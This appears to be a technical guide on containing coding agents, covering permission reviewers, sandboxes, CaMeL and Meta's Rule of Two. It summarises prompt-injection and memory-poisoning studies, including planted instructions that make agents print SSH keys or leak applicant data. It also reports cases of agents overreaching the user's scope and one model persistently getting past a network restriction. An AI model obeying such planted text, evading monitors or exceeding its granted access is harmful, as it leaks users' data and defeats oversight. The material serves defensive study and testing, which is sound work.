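People also tend to put off the decision when they write rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group had to approve each action, another had an automatic reviewer, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

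The group with rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than the group that approved every action and 14.5 points less than the group with the reviewer. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran.

The participants who were asked to approve each action did much better than Anthropic's testers. By Yan's figures, they blocked roughly 60% of the overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, which described everyday actions in plain words. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that people can be useful reviewers when the questions are few and easy to understand.

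### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode divides actions into three tiers:

1. Reads, searches and other operations that can't change anything run immediately, as do commands that match a narrow allow rule.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. Current versions send changes to protected files, such as Git and editor settings, to the reviewer.
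3. The reviewer checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests, most calls to outside tools, and the work of any sub-agents.

The reviewer works in two stages. In the first, it gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. Claude Code blocks the action only if both stages result in a decision to block.

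If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions, and the second stage wrongly clears a share $m_2$ of those that the first one caught, the overall false negative rate is

$$m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

The second stage can therefore only add to the misses. Its purpose is to reduce the false positive rate, which is the product of the two stages' rates. Anthropic published these results:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
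|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

By the formula, the second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions and 4% of the theft attempts that the first stage had caught. A company with very sensitive data might prefer the first stage alone, but about one in every 12 harmless actions would then raise a false alarm.

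The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so with sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 5.7% for data theft comes from a larger set of attempts, but Anthropic generated them artificially. Both figures are for a reviewer built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default reviewer now uses Sonnet 5 and has many more rules, so current rates may differ.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

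The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't sway the reviewer towards approving a bad action, and the results of tool calls, which are where planted instructions usually arrive. If a planted instruction on a web page leads the agent to try to send its key file to an outside address, the reviewer receives the command but not the page. The command would send keys to an address the user never mentioned, which is enough reason to block it.

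But the reviewer may also lack facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't verify that the job belongs to the user. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to injection.

Under the current default rules, the reviewer should block several actions that could leak data: sending sensitive data to outside addresses, pushing secrets to a public repository, changing where Git uploads go, and printing a live key into the conversation. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve data theft, even at the user's request, but it still has to recognise the theft.

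In auto mode, the agent lists the hosts that a sandboxed command needs, and the reviewer judges them together with the command. Approval opens those hosts for that command only, so it leaves no permanent entry on the allowlist.

Other defaults may be too loose for a company with private data. The reviewer normally allows read-only web requests, which can still leak data. It also lets the agent push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one, unless the content breaks another rule.

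Users can state limits in conversation, such as "don't push", and the reviewer will enforce them. But it rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long history, which does not affect deny rules.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code shows permission prompts again. If the reviewer returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Anthropic recommends that people still review sensitive operations themselves. It also keeps manual approval as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

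### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex's Auto-review makes decisions only at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists triggers such as a command that needs to run outside the sandbox, a blocked network request, or an edit outside the writable folders. Some MCP tool calls also need review, depending on how the tool or the company has labelled them.

Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review. OpenAI gives an illustrative example of 10,000 actions from its own use. The sandbox permitted 9,280, and Auto-review checked the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

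This design depends heavily on the quality of the sandbox. If an allowlist contains a file-sharing service, Codex can upload a file there without Auto-review examining the request. In Claude Code, the reviewer might still flag such a command, even if the network rules allow the destination.

Auto-review is a Codex agent with a narrower task. It reads the conversation, relevant tool results and the exact request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks to fill in missing facts, such as who owns a job. Because it reads tool results, an instruction planted in one can reach it too.

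OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, so the false negative rate is 100% minus the recall.

| Test | Recall | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injection: remote code, stolen secrets and uploads | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The injection figure covers the attacks most relevant to data leaks. Recall falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly cases that weren't serious enough for the reviewer to block. These percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because each company wrote its own test cases.

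Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI staff had approved. This shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that staff would approve, but it is poor evidence that the approvals were right, since people approve nearly everything.

OpenAI does not treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look normal or do its damage inside the sandbox.

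Codex stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, which goes through Auto-review again. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox first, for example by allowing one specific test command instead of everything that starts with `python`.

### When nobody has stated the limits

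The first independent test of auto mode produced far worse results than Anthropic's. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work that made the user's goal clear but not its limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose files it may delete. The researchers checked 253 state-changing actions against an answer key and found that auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far.

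Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% arises because Ji and colleagues counted harmful edits that never went to the reviewer as misses for the whole system, while Anthropic's figure covers only actions that the reviewer judged. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not send to the reviewer. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state.

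The reviewer still missed 70.3% of the excessive actions among the 160 it did examine, so unreviewed edits explain only a small part of the difference. The main reason for the difference is that Anthropic collected overeager actions from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that left out limits. Both figures can be correct, and a company's own rate will depend on how clearly its developers describe their tasks. The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the permitted actions.

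In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested that explanation in a follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same tasks in newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The reviewers approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result, so the reviewer could not have known about it.

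The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, such as permission to delete only files belonging to a named user, in a named environment, for a named component. They gave the reviewers the same recorded actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
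| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" figures differ from those in the live runs because the reviewers don't always give the same answer. Given the same 24 actions three times, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

A stronger reviewer model didn't reliably help. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code missed far fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

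Clear limits improved the agents' work as well as the reviewers'. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with a scope statement of a sentence or two, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

Some errors remained. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. This is worrying for data leaks because a small upload can look minor but be impossible to take back.

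Hiding tool results from the reviewer also led to more wrong approvals. In a separate test with several models, reviewers that knew the limits but not the tool results approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when they also had the results. However, showing tool results to the reviewer would weaken Anthropic's main defence against injection. A safer compromise, which Claude Code supports, is a hook that looks up a fact, such as the job's owner, and passes only that fact to the reviewer.

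Yang and colleagues took every scope statement from the answer key, so the statements were complete, which a busy developer's won't always be. They tested well-meant requests, not attacks. A clear scope should help against injection, because an upload the attacker wants would fall outside it, but they didn't measure this.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode more directly in a two-week exercise for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks, including data theft, into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public.

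Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the false negative rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than fit the reviewer to examples it had already seen. Anthropic reported these figures, and warns that the 7% rate doesn't apply to normal use.

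Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each, using the same browser tools for both products. The attacks aimed at irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. The company had developed them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not part of the comparison.

| Product and model | No reviewer | With automatic review |
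|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% for each model |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero for Claude Code is weak evidence about its reviewer, because the models resisted almost every attack on their own. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex is better evidence of what a reviewer and a sandbox can add, since its attack success rate fell by about 70%.

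A product with a perfect score on 72 scenarios could also still fail on others. If 4% of all similar scenarios could defeat it, a random sample of 72 would contain none of them about 5% of the time. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, so its 5.83% may be out of date. A researcher later got past auto mode in repeated trials.

### Fixing permissions before the agent reads anything

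When a reviewer judges each action, the agent may already have read a planted instruction. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a research system that sets permissions beforehand. A language model is given only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks this list and freezes it before any agent opens a file.

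Each item on the list is a capability, written $(e, \varphi)$. Here $e$ is a type of effect (reading, writing or running a command), and $\varphi$ is a test of the details, such as whether a file is inside the `src` folder. When an agent proposes to use tool $t$ with details $a$, the harness runs the call only if the agent's set of capabilities $\Sigma$ contains a match:

$$\exists\,(e,\varphi)\in\Sigma \;\text{ such that }\; \mathit{eff}(t)=e \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(a)\text{ is true}$$

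where $\mathit{eff}(t)$ is the type of effect that the tool has. The harness keeps $\Sigma$ outside the conversation, so nothing that an agent reads can add to it.

CapScope also gives each agent in a team a different set of permissions. Suppose one agent runs the tests and another repairs the code, and a poisoned test result contains an instruction to replace a security key in `src`. Writing to `src` is a normal part of the task, so a single policy for the whole team would permit it. Under CapScope, the first agent has no permission to write, so the harness blocks the change.

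Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They planted the same instruction in five places, such as a README file or the test output, and ran every combination three times, for 300 runs. The instruction was for an agent to run a program in the project or change a file, neither of which the repair required.

| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Repair finished | Average time |
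|---|---|---|---|
| No extra limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| One general list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The general list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. CapScope stopped all but three attacks, even though the model proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs. All three successful attacks came through a file of standing instructions that the agent loads automatically.

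CapScope finished as many repairs as the single task policy and four fewer than the agents with no extra limits. Two of its seven failures happened because the initial list left out a permission the repair needed. It was also much slower on average, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. Its median run time was 208 seconds.

The CapScope tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and tasks that took minutes. A long job is harder to predict from file names, so CapScope might refuse more legitimate steps or need more approvals from a person. CapScope also does not prevent data leaks by itself. An agent that may read one file and write to another can copy private data between them, and a permitted test command can run any code in the project. A company would still need file limits and egress control as well as CapScope.

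A developer can apply the principle without the software by listing the folders, commands and destinations for a task before the agent starts, and by giving the agent that reads outside material fewer permissions than the one that publishes code.

### Sorting actions into four groups

These results support a simple way to sort actions. An engineer takes each type of action that the agent might need and asks the following questions in order, stopping at the first yes:

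1. Would the action be wrong even if the user asked for it? If so, the agent may never take it.
2. Does the sandbox contain all its effects, and can the team undo them? If so, it can run without approval.
3. Could it show private data to new people, or cause serious harm that the team can't undo? If so, a person decides.

An automatic reviewer handles everything that gets three noes.

| Decision | Examples | How to apply it |
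|---|---|---|
| Never | Sending patient records or credentials to an outside service; turning off the sandbox; changing the agent's own permissions | Keep the data and the route out of the sandbox; add a deny rule as a second barrier |
| Allow | Reading and editing source files; running tests without network access | Permit it in the sandbox, with configuration files read-only |
| Ask a person | Publishing a package; merging into the main branch; giving a new outside service access to private code | An ask rule, backed by a credential that can't complete the action alone |
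| Review | Installing a new package from the company's mirror; calling an internal test service; pushing to the task's own branch | Auto mode or Auto-review, with a written scope |

Blocking actions in the "never" group should not depend on a reviewer. Claude Code has a `hard_deny` list of actions to block even when the user requests them, but a model still checks whether an action matches. The list is useful for prohibitions that are hard to express as a file or network rule, such as including patient details in a bug report.

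For the "review" group, the developer should write the scope into the task, for example: "Change only files in src and tests. Push only to the branch fix-login in this repository. Send data nowhere else." In Claude Code, an administrator can also list the databases and folders that hold sensitive data and say who may receive it. The company should set these rules centrally, because the reviewer ignores them in a project's own files, where a stranger could have written them.

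The person approving an action should see the exact data, its destination and whether the team can undo the action. A planted instruction may have influenced the agent's description of the request, so the person should judge the command itself. Approving a plan at the start is also worthwhile, since people seem to read plans more carefully, but it can't account for an instruction that the agent finds later.

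If nobody is available, the agent should treat "ask a person" as a refusal and leave the request for the morning. If a task regularly produces more than a few approval requests, developers are likely to stop reading them, so the team should change the sandbox or divide the task differently.

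## Keeping long unattended runs contained

An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started a coding agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, gives this as an example of work that auto mode makes possible. Anthropic says Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

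A longer run gives a planted instruction more chances to work. The agent reads more outside text with nobody watching, and an instruction that fails once may work when the agent rereads the page or finds a different version elsewhere. The agent also writes notes and summaries that it relies on later.

The agent's own behaviour can also get worse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs until it trained them to do better. OpenAI also reported that a model built for long tasks kept trying until it got past a restriction on network access, with no attacker involved. A sandbox for overnight work therefore has to withstand hours of attempts by a capable agent to get past its restrictions, even if the agent never reads a hostile page.

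### How an instruction outlasts the session

Coding agents read standing instructions from files so that developers don't have to explain a project every time. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and Codex loads AGENTS.md. The agent tends to treat the contents of these files as the user's wishes. Anthropic warns that if an injection gets into such a file, the agent reloads it every time it starts. The attacker then no longer needs the agent to revisit the original page.

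In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted instructions directly in a made-up user's files and then gave the agent ordinary tasks, with ten trials for each combination. One instruction told it to add code that prints the user's private SSH key to every new Python file. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed in eight trials and GPT-5.2 in three, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never did. The stronger models did much worse with an instruction that looked like routine set-up, which led Opus 4.7 to install an outdated package with known flaws in nine trials and GPT-5.5 in eight.

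Even when a model refused, the instruction often stayed in the file. Over three successive sessions, Opus 4.7 never added the key-printing code, but it left the planted rule in place every time, so a later session on a weaker model could still have obeyed it. Haiku's rate of adding the code rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the third. By then the project contained code that followed the rule, and Haiku seemed to take that code as a precedent. GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, but in one example it copied the instruction into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the project.

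It is less clear how easily an outsider can get text into these files. Gadgil and colleagues tried during an initial exploration and did not readily succeed. But *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes an attack built for this that got instructions from outside sources into Claude Code's persistent memory 66.9% of the time on average, and into that of OpenClaw, another agent, 73.7% of the time. A warning in the prompt made such writes much less likely but gave limited protection once the instruction was in memory. A defender should therefore assume that planted text can reach memory, and focus on controlling what gets written there.

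An attacker may not need prompt injection. Developers copy CLAUDE.md files from public repositories, along with whatever instructions they contain. Gadgil and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious package changed Claude Code's global memory and one of its hooks, so the compromise persisted across projects and restarts. Anthropic has since blocked that attack.

Some agents store memories in a database and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a new task. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems with office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The researchers planted text in a single tool result in the first session, then let the agent continue with normal work. In 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. Tuning the text to each system raised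 the range to 30% to 71%.

The planted text also spread, because the agent acted on it and then stored a record of what it had done. With one system, A-MEM, about 63% of the later sessions that retrieved tuned text got at least some of it from newer copies. Deleting only the original entry may therefore leave the instruction working. These agents weren't writing code, so the percentages may not apply to coding agents, but a coding agent that saves notes about its own work could spread an instruction in the same way.

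The summaries that replace a long conversation history can also carry instructions, including ones that nobody gave. Willison describes a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a model in training added instructions to its own summary, telling itself it was free of the roles that bind other chatbots. No attacker was involved, OpenAI saw no change in behaviour, and a later summary left the text out.

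If a prompt injection causes an agent to add a scheduled job to the developer's machine, the job can keep running after the conversation ends, without a model triggering it. Under Anthropic's default rules, the auto mode reviewer is supposed to block new scheduled jobs and SSH keys that would give lasting access, but it can miss them.

### Clearing out old state

The simplest countermeasure is to start each task in a new container or virtual machine and delete it afterwards. Anthropic does this for code run in its claude.ai chat product, where files last for one session. Deleting the environment removes scheduled jobs, altered settings and background programs without anyone having to find them. This doesn't help if the next environment loads the same memory folder, so that folder should also start from a reviewed copy.

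Instruction files should be read-only while the agent works. A team should add CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and any files they reference to the sandbox's protected paths, rather than assume the product already covers them. This is rarely inconvenient, because project conventions seldom change overnight.

Memory is harder to protect because it is meant to change. The agent can write proposed notes to a separate file, and a person can review the changes before any later session loads them. Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review for changes to high-impact files, and suggest dividing memory into levels so that a low-trust note can supply a fact but can't override a safety rule. For example, "The tests take nine minutes" is harmless as a low-trust note, but a reviewer should reject "Always upload the test log to this address" at any level.

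Each time the harness summarizes the history, it can reinsert the original task and its limits, so the agent sees the developer's exact wording even if the summary has lost or added something. For a very long job, it may be better to start a new session from the task description and the current code, without a summary.

Credentials should expire at the end of the phase that needs them, and a broker should issue a new token for the next phase. Expiry does not stop an injected instruction saved in the agent's memory, because a later session will load the instruction and receive its own valid token.

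### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

These measures reduce what carries over between sessions, but one session can still read a hostile page and leak data minutes later. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's three conditions into a limit on each session. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
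- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to supervise it, or the company needs some other reliable check. For coding work, the possible pairs look roughly like this:

| Properties | Work the agent can do | Work it has to give up |
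|---|---|---|
| A and B | Repair private code after reading a public bug report | Publish the result or contact outside services without approval |
| A and C | Research a library on the open web, or test public code | See private code, patient records or useful credentials |
| B and C | Change internal systems quickly and without supervision | Read public issues, web pages or unfamiliar packages |

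Meta's coding example is an internal agent that can access sensitive systems or private data (B) and change state or communicate externally (C). The design filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it, and a person can release material that the filter wrongly held back. This would suit routine changes to a company's own systems but not most bug fixing, because the source code of a newly installed package is also untrustworthy input.

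If the company enforces the limits outside the model, even a persuasive injected instruction can't get the agent to both read private data and send it outside. Meta's rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes, and Meta presents it as a supplement to giving the agent as few privileges as possible. Overnight coding is a clear example of the background work that Meta admits is hard to fit into the rule, since asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

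Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called the rule the best practical advice then available and liked that it covers changes of state as well as theft. He also cited a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. He later added a correction because Meta's diagram had marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent without private data can still do harm if a stranger's text controls what it changes, for example by publishing malicious code.

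Meta allows an agent to switch between pairs during a session if the switch goes only one way. The agent might browse the web first, then lose network access for the rest of the session before it opens internal systems. Restoring access would be unsafe because text planted by an attacker may still be in the context. Memory creates a similar problem between sessions. If a browsing session writes notes and a later session loads them next to private code, the later session has read untrustworthy input even if it never opens a web page.

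### Dividing an overnight task

Suppose a company wants an agent to replace a library that has a security flaw, and its private code uses the library in 60 places. The agent needs public documentation and private code, and the result has to reach the shared repository. The team can divide the work so that no agent has all three conditions for a leak:

| Phase | What it can read | Network | What it passes on |
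|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Public web pages | Open web | A short form with fixed fields |
| Checking program | The form | None needed | The form, if every field is valid |
| Repair agent | The form, private code and packages installed in advance | None | A set of code changes |
| Publishing program | The code changes | The Git proxy only | An upload, after a person's review |

Each agent starts in its own virtual machine. A person writes the research question, which names the public library and nothing about the company's code. The research agent fills in a form such as this one:

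```json
{
  "package": "example-parser",
  "fixed_version": "4.2.1",
  "renamed_functions": [{"old": "load", "new": "read_file"}]
}
```

The checking program is ordinary code with no language model, so it doesn't follow instructions written in the form. It confirms that the company already uses the package, that the private mirror has that version, and that the new function names exist in the package's code. It rejects every other field, including free-text notes, which would be convenient but would let a planted instruction reach the repair agent.

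A valid form can still contain false information. A hijacked research agent could name a version that has a different flaw, so the program should also check the version against an independent list of known vulnerabilities.

Information should move only from the research agent to the repair agent. If the repair agent could send questions back, an instruction planted in a package could make it include private code in a question, and the research agent could then send that code anywhere. Any questions the repair agent has overnight should wait for a person.

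The code changes need review too, because the Git proxy can't detect a secret hidden in an ordinary commit. An upload to a public repository should wait until someone can review it in the morning, but automatic uploads to a private branch may be acceptable if everyone who can read the branch is allowed to see the data.

The main drawback is that the repair agent can't look up an unexpected error at 2 a.m. The team can put more documentation in its environment beforehand, which is reasonably safe because that environment is offline, but some problems will still stop the agent. The design patterns in a 2025 paper by 11 researchers make the same tradeoff between capability and safety. They gain safety by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks, according to Willison (2025) in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

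### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", separates planning from reading within a single task. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the research system works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out which tools to call.
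2. A special interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program needs a detail from a stranger's text, such as an email address, a second model extracts it. This quarantined model has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) calls these tags capabilities. The interpreter also tracks which values derive from which others.
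5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's security policies.

Willison had proposed the separation into two models in 2023, but without the tags, an injection could still change the data used in the plan. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document using the address in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The program then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker. With tags, the interpreter can detect that the address came from an untrusted source, and either refuse the call or ask the user.

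CaMeL's fixed program stops planted text from adding new actions, although the text may still affect which planned branch the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that this guarantee holds only if the quarantined model doesn't control part of the program's flow. Protection against sending the wrong data to the wrong place depends on the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. Willison was enthusiastic about the design but nervous about that burden.

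CaMeL is poorly suited to debugging. A developer usually reads an error and then decides which file to open, but CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before it receives any output. CaMeL works much better for jobs with predictable steps, such as collecting version numbers from 40 bug reports and filling in a table. A company could use CaMeL for that part of an overnight run and an offline sandbox for the repair. Rahman and Kim's simpler planner and reader stopped every leak in their tests, but the task was only to summarise a page.

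CaMeL may also help with privacy. The planning model is given only the user's request, so its provider never receives the private files, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the company's own machines.

### When one agent trusts another's report

Long runs often use an orchestrator, an agent that gives parts of the job to sub-agents and combines their results. Protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each of which used CaMeL without extra data policies. They asked the team to summarize job applicants from a database that contained a planted instruction and send the summary to a colleague.

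The database agent and the orchestrator followed their original plans. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because text that one agent handled as untrusted reached the next as a trusted command.

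The multi-CaMeL paper argues that if agents can put tool results into each other's instructions, any team with an untrusted tool has some user request for which outside text can alter the plan. To prevent this, multi-CaMeL gives each handover two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool result from entering it. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see.

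Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attacks per setup, but the attacks were a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no protection. Multi-CaMeL's design is therefore better evidence for its security than its zero attack success rate.

On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. Most of the loss came from having to plan in advance, so a company that already accepts CaMeL's lower success rate loses little more by separating the channels.

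Claude Code's auto mode is less strict, and its reviewer checks both ends of a handover to a sub-agent. Anthropic explains that inside a sub-agent, the orchestrator's request takes the place of the user's message, so almost any task looks authorised. Before the sub-agent starts, the reviewer can still compare the request with what the user asked for, so it checks the request then and can refuse it.

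When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines everything it did, in case it began following planted text partway through. If something looks wrong, Claude Code still passes the report to the orchestrator but adds a warning, which only helps if the orchestrator acts on it. The check may also miss a sub-agent that did nothing suspicious except copy a planted instruction into its report. For an unattended run with private data, a form with fixed fields is safer than a written report with a warning.

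### What to do with a refusal at 3 a.m.

Refusals are common enough to plan for. At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal by auto mode, according to Vorwerck. If no person is available, the agent can look for a safer route, leave the action for the morning, or stop. The right choice depends on what it was trying to do:

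| Refused action | Overnight response |
|---|---|
| Downloading a file that is already in the package mirror | Let the agent try the permitted source |
| Adding a new package, merging code or publishing a release | Put the request in a queue and continue with work that doesn't depend on it |
| Sending private data out, searching for other credentials or changing its own permissions | Stop the run and keep the environment for inspection |

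Agents often find an acceptable solution when they try again after a refusal. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex did so after more than half of its refusals. Auto mode likewise instructs the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block. But the agent has to respect the difference between the two, and OpenAI's persistent model shows why a company shouldn't rely on that. A limit on refusals at least reduces the number of attempts.

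Claude Code and Codex keep their usual limits on refusals during overnight runs. Both have a limit of three refusals in a row. Claude Code also has a limit of 20 in a session, and Codex has a limit of ten in the last 50 reviews. Many overnight jobs use non-interactive mode, where Claude Code can't fall back on permission prompts, so Anthropic says it ends the process.

Harmless work can also reach these limits. At Anthropic's published false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would get 20 mistaken refusals in about 5,000 harmless actions. A team running very long jobs should therefore save progress regularly and divide the work into shorter sessions rather than raise the limit, which would give a hijacked agent more attempts. For uploads of private data, stopping at the first refusal is more sensible than waiting for the third.

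The queue should record the same details as a daytime approval request, including the exact command, data and destination. It is safest to carry out an approved action in a new session, because the old one may still contain the text that prompted the request.

A program outside the sandbox should stop the run. Willison describes a test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger in which auto mode let Claude Code start a malicious program. In a few runs, the agent noticed and tried to shut the program down, but auto mode blocked the command. Pausing the whole virtual machine and cutting its network connection would have stopped the program without the agent's help or auto mode's approval, and would have preserved the evidence for investigators.

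## Testing and monitoring the sandbox

A mistake in a sandbox's settings can go unnoticed for months, because a coding agent works equally well whether or not it can read a credentials file. A team can look for such mistakes by planting a fake secret in the agent's environment and trying to get it out. The team also needs logs, because no test covers everything the agent will read later.

### Testing with a fake secret

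A full test has these steps:

1. Copy the agent's environment, with the same sandbox, settings and proxies but no real data, and plant fake secrets in it.
2. Use an ordinary script, with no model involved, to check that forbidden reads and connections fail.
3. List every place where outside text can reach the agent, including web pages, bug reports, error logs, package documentation, test output, MCP tools and saved memory.
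4. Put a harmless test instruction in one of those places, asking the agent to send a fake secret to a server that the team owns.
5. Give the agent a real task that requires it to read that place, with the settings that developers normally use.
6. Record whether the agent read the instruction, whether it obeyed, and which layer blocked the action.
7. Run the same task without the instruction, in case the agent sends the secret for some other reason, then move on to the next place.

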